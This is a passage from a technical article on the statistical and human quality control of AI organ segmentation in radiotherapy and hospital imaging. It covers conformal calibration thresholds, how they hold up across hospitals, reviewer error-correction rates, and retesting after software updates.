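Conformal risk control keeps the average missed fraction within the limit over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter method, risk-controlling prediction sets, requires that at least 90% of possible calibration sets give a threshold whose true average missed fraction is within the limit.

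The smallest sample for this stricter guarantee follows from the kind of failure that is hardest to detect. Suppose the true average missed fraction is 10% because the network misses the organ completely in one patient out of ten and outlines it perfectly in the others. The chance that *n* calibration patients include none of the misses is 0.9ⁿ, and the hospital would then wrongly believe that the network was perfect. This chance has to be 10% or less:

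$$0.9^n \le 0.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} = 21.9$$

So the hospital needs 22 scans for a 10% limit. For a 5% limit, 0.95ⁿ must fall to 0.1, which takes 45 scans. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for test sets, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%. These minimums apply to any network, however good.

Both methods limit an average, so one patient's mask could lack a whole kidney while the average stays within the limit. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) describes an alternative that considers patients individually. For each calibration scan, the method finds the highest threshold that keeps the missed fraction within a tolerance. It then picks one of these thresholds that is low enough for most of the scans. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the next patient's missed fraction stays within the tolerance.

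### Thresholds that did not transfer

In August 2026, Adhikary and colleagues tested whether such limits still hold on scans from elsewhere. They trained nnU-Net on AMOS and used the stricter method to set a threshold for each of 12 organs, with a 10% limit. On AMOS scans not used for calibration, every organ stayed within the limit in at least 95% of repeated trials. When they applied the same thresholds to the 163 RAOS test patients, 7 of the 12 organs exceeded the limit.

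The last column of the table gives the number of RAOS scans that Adhikary and colleagues needed to set a new, usable threshold. They called a threshold usable if the limit held on other RAOS scans and the mean precision was at least 0.5.

| Organ | AMOS threshold | Missed on AMOS | Missed on RAOS | Local scans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.892 | 6.3% | 8.5% | 25 |
| Stomach | 0.282 | 6.1% | 8.5% | 25 |
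| Bladder | 0.277 | 6.1% | 8.8% | 25 |
| Spleen | 0.861 | 6.4% | 10.5% | 25 |
| Left kidney | 0.690 | 6.4% | 13.0% | 25 |
| Right kidney | 0.741 | 6.4% | 14.3% | 25 |
| Pancreas | 0.107 | 6.3% | 15.2% | about 40 |
| Oesophagus | 0.050 | 6.4% | 15.2% | about 80 |
| Gallbladder | 0.051 | 6.3% | 16.1% | not usable with 100 |
| Duodenum | 0.024 | 6.3% | 29.7% | not usable with 100 |
| Each adrenal gland | 0.000 | 0% | 0% | not usable with 100 |

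The adrenal glands met the limit only because a threshold of 0 labels every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland. A small calibration sample can also make limits appear to hold by lowering the thresholds. When Adhikary and colleagues calibrated on 59 AMOS scans instead of all 236, the typical number of organs over the limit on RAOS fell from seven to two. The network was no better, but the smaller sample had lowered the thresholds, to 0.614 for the liver, so the masks included more tissue from outside the organs.

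For the spleen and kidneys, part of the excess comes from the method, which picks the highest threshold that meets the limit. Where the network is good, that threshold is above the usual 0.5, so the segmentation leaves out more of the organ. A hospital could cap the threshold at 0.5. The limit would still hold on the calibration data, and fewer organs might exceed it elsewhere.

The figure of 25 local scans also depends on a lenient standard for precision. Among the six organs that met that standard, the lowest precision was 0.62, and the masks missed only about 1% of the organ. A mask with that precision is about 1.6 times the size of the real organ, too large for measuring its volume. If the hospital required a precision of 0.75, the bladder, stomach and right kidney would no longer qualify at 25 scans. An enlarged mask can still help a reviewer find parts of the organ that the ordinary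 mask missed, because it is likely to cover them.

Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 local scans for the same six organs, but its weaker guarantee allows worse results in individual patients. With 25 scans, its masks missed more than 10% of the organ in up to 17.4% of patients, depending on the organ, and the worst masks missed almost the entire gallbladder or right kidney. With the stricter method, masks missed more than 10% of the organ in no more than 1.0% of patients.

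Each guarantee applies to one organ at a time. With 12 organs and a 10% chance of a bad threshold for each, at least one limit may well not hold. Dividing the 10% among the 12 organs solves this, but the six easier organs then needed 50 to 60 scans. All these numbers are probably optimistic, because the calibration and test scans came from the same RAOS collection and the study used only one network.

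Averaged over the 12 organs, the missed fraction was 11.1% both in RAOS patients without surgery and in those who had part of an organ removed, and 12.2% in those who had a whole organ removed. For the remaining organs, the change of hospital therefore seems to matter more than the operation. But the calculation excludes removed organs, so it does not cover phantom organs. Lowering the gallbladder's threshold to 0.051 can only make a phantom gallbladder larger or more likely.

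*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* reports a similar transfer problem in photographs of skin lesions. Its method marks the pixels where a mask is probably wrong and limits the average share of errors left unmarked. When thresholds set on one image collection were applied to a second, that share exceeded the limits. Recalibrating with 100 images from the second collection brought the average back within them.

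The same paper shows that a method can meet an overall limit on unmarked errors and still miss many errors far from the mask's edge. The method left 32% of these errors unmarked on skin photographs and 36% on breast ultrasound. Setting a separate limit for them reduced the shares to 19% and 21%, and increased the marked area by 2 and 5 percentage points of the image.

Averages over patients have the same weakness. If the network misses 6% of the kidney in nine patients out of ten and 40% in the tenth, who has had surgery, the average is 9.4%, which is within a 10% limit. A separate limit for operated patients would expose the problem, but under the stricter rule the hospital would need at least 22 patients with outlines for each type of operation. For rarer operations, reviewing every mask is more realistic.

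### A range for the predicted Dice score

A hospital without access to a product's probabilities cannot adjust the thresholds, but it can apply a conformal method to the predicted Dice score of a finished mask. *Conformal Performance Range Prediction for Segmentation Output Quality Control* does this by replacing the single predicted score with a range.

In the simplest version, the hospital predicts the Dice score for each calibration scan, measures the true score against a reference outline and records the size of the error. For a 90% range, it sorts the *n* errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 19 scans, this is the 18th. If that error is 0.08, a new mask with a predicted score of 0.88 gets a range of 0.80 to 0.96. The hospital can accept the mask if the bottom of the range is above its minimum acceptable score. A 90% range needs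 at least nine calibration scans, and the method works with any estimate of the Dice score, including one from reverse classification accuracy.

The 90% is again an average over all patients. If one patient in twenty has had surgery, the range could be wrong for every one of them and still be right for 90% of patients overall. Patients who have had surgery therefore need their own calibration.

### How well reviewers correct errors

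Every limit described so far leaves some bad masks for a person to find. Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025), in *OSAIRIS*, planted errors in the outlines from a radiotherapy tool and asked clinicians to edit the outlines as usual. The clinicians removed 72% of the errors in the head and neck and 81% of those in the pelvis. They link the remaining errors to anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The effect seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

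Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured how far doctors move a wrong outline. Software transferred outlines of bladder cancer treatment targets from one scan to another taken later in the same session, and thirteen doctors corrected them. The researchers chose places where two algorithms' outlines differed by more than 5 mm and where nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the true position. The doctors did not know which algorithm had drawn each outline.

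After correction, an average of 70% of the distance error remained. The best doctor left 43%, and the least effective removed almost none. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. Doctors with more than two years of experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than beginners did. A bladder cancer target is harder to correct than a liver because it includes tissue around the tumour with no visible edge. The study suggests that a mask can be several millimetres wrong and still pass a careful review, but it provides little evidence about gross errors such as phantom organs.

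Later checks may not catch errors that the mask review misses. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, gave five physicists 20 automated prostate plans, four of which had the wrong safety margin around the treatment target. Two physicists did not check the margins and missed all four errors. The other three found every error but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct plans. These errors were in margins rather than masks, and five physicists from one hospital are a small sample, but a department should still not count on the plan check as a backup.

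The Royal College's advice fits these findings: reviewers should check each structure in all three views, starting with the treatment target and the organs next to it, where an error changes the dose most. It also recommends checklists, protected time, and extra time for situations where the tool is known to do badly. A hospital can repeat the planted-error test on its own staff, using errors typical of altered anatomy, such as a kidney mask in a patient without that kidney.

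### Choosing which masks to review

British radiotherapy guidance requires a person to review every mask. Temple and Rowbottom suggest that this review may soon become unnecessary if quality checks are accurate enough. Outside radiotherapy, reviewing every mask may never have been practical, for example when software measures organ volumes in thousands of old scans.

In a hypothetical hospital, a tool segments 1,000 scans and produces 50 bad masks. A failure detector flags 80% of the bad masks (40) and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 good ones (95). Reviewers therefore see 135 scans, and 10 bad masks are accepted without review. Bad masks make up 1.2% of the 865 scans accepted this way, compared with 5% of all scans.

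Now suppose that 100 of the patients have had a relevant operation and that 30 of the 50 bad masks are theirs. If the detector works equally well on everyone, six of the ten bad masks it misses belong to operated patients. Sending all 100 operated patients' scans to review, whether or not the detector flags them, adds 69 scans to the workload and lets reviewers see those six masks.

Reviewers also leave some errors uncorrected. In the last column of the table, we assume that they correct 75% of the bad masks they see, a rate between the two that Constantinou and colleagues reported.

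| Who gets a review | Scans reviewed | Bad masks nobody sees | Bad masks left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Flagged scans | 135 | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged scans and all operated patients | 204 | 4 | 15.5 |

Reviewing all 1,000 scans leaves only three fewer bad masks than reviewing 204. In practice the difference could be smaller, because someone who checks 1,000 scans may spend less time on each. If a hospital has to review every mask, it can use the same rule to decide which ones get a second reader.

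The example assumes that the detector works as well after surgery as before it, which nobody has shown. If it caught only half of the bad masks in operated patients, the number of bad masks that reviewers never see would rise from 10 to 19 if they checked only flagged scans, but would stay at 4 if they also checked all operated patients.

### After a software update

A new version of a tool can be better on average and still fail where the old one did not. When MD Anderson upgraded RayStation in 2025, the new version merged the separate models into one that covers 70 organs, and eight of the existing organ models had changed. Barati and colleagues reran the new version on the same patients used to test the old one, 18 each for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis. The averages changed little. For example, the Dice score rose from 0.87 to 0.89 for the jaw and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the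 oesophagus in the chest. But in one chest patient, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall.

The paper's plots comparing the two versions leave out this patient, so a reader who looked only at them would not learn of the failure. The test also caught the failure partly by luck, because an error that affects 5% of patients has only a 60% chance of appearing among 18. The abdominal models were new to the hospital, and the 20 patients used to test them can now serve as the baseline for the next upgrade. Adding patients with a missing kidney, a stent or barium to such a collection would make it a test of altered anatomy as well.

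The Royal College recommends rerunning the tool on a fixed library of local scans at least once a year and after any change in the imaging system. A new CT reconstruction method, new hardware or a different software library can change the results even if the segmentation software stays the same. Gradual changes are hard to spot in daily work, because reviewers get used to an error that slowly becomes more common. The library of scans should grow over time, for example by adding failures that staff report.

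Any conformal threshold also needs recalibrating after the network is updated, because the guarantee applies only to the network that produced the calibration masks. Adhikary and colleagues found that replacing the average of five networks with one of the five changed the missed fraction by only 0.002 on average. But a vendor's retrained model could differ from the old one much more than those five networks differ from one another.

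Finally, the hospital has to know which version of the tool produced each mask. Most products write their name and version into the file, but other radiotherapy systems can drop this information when they process the file. The Royal College therefore advises archiving the original files. If a later test reveals a fault in one version, staff can find the patients whose masks that version produced.
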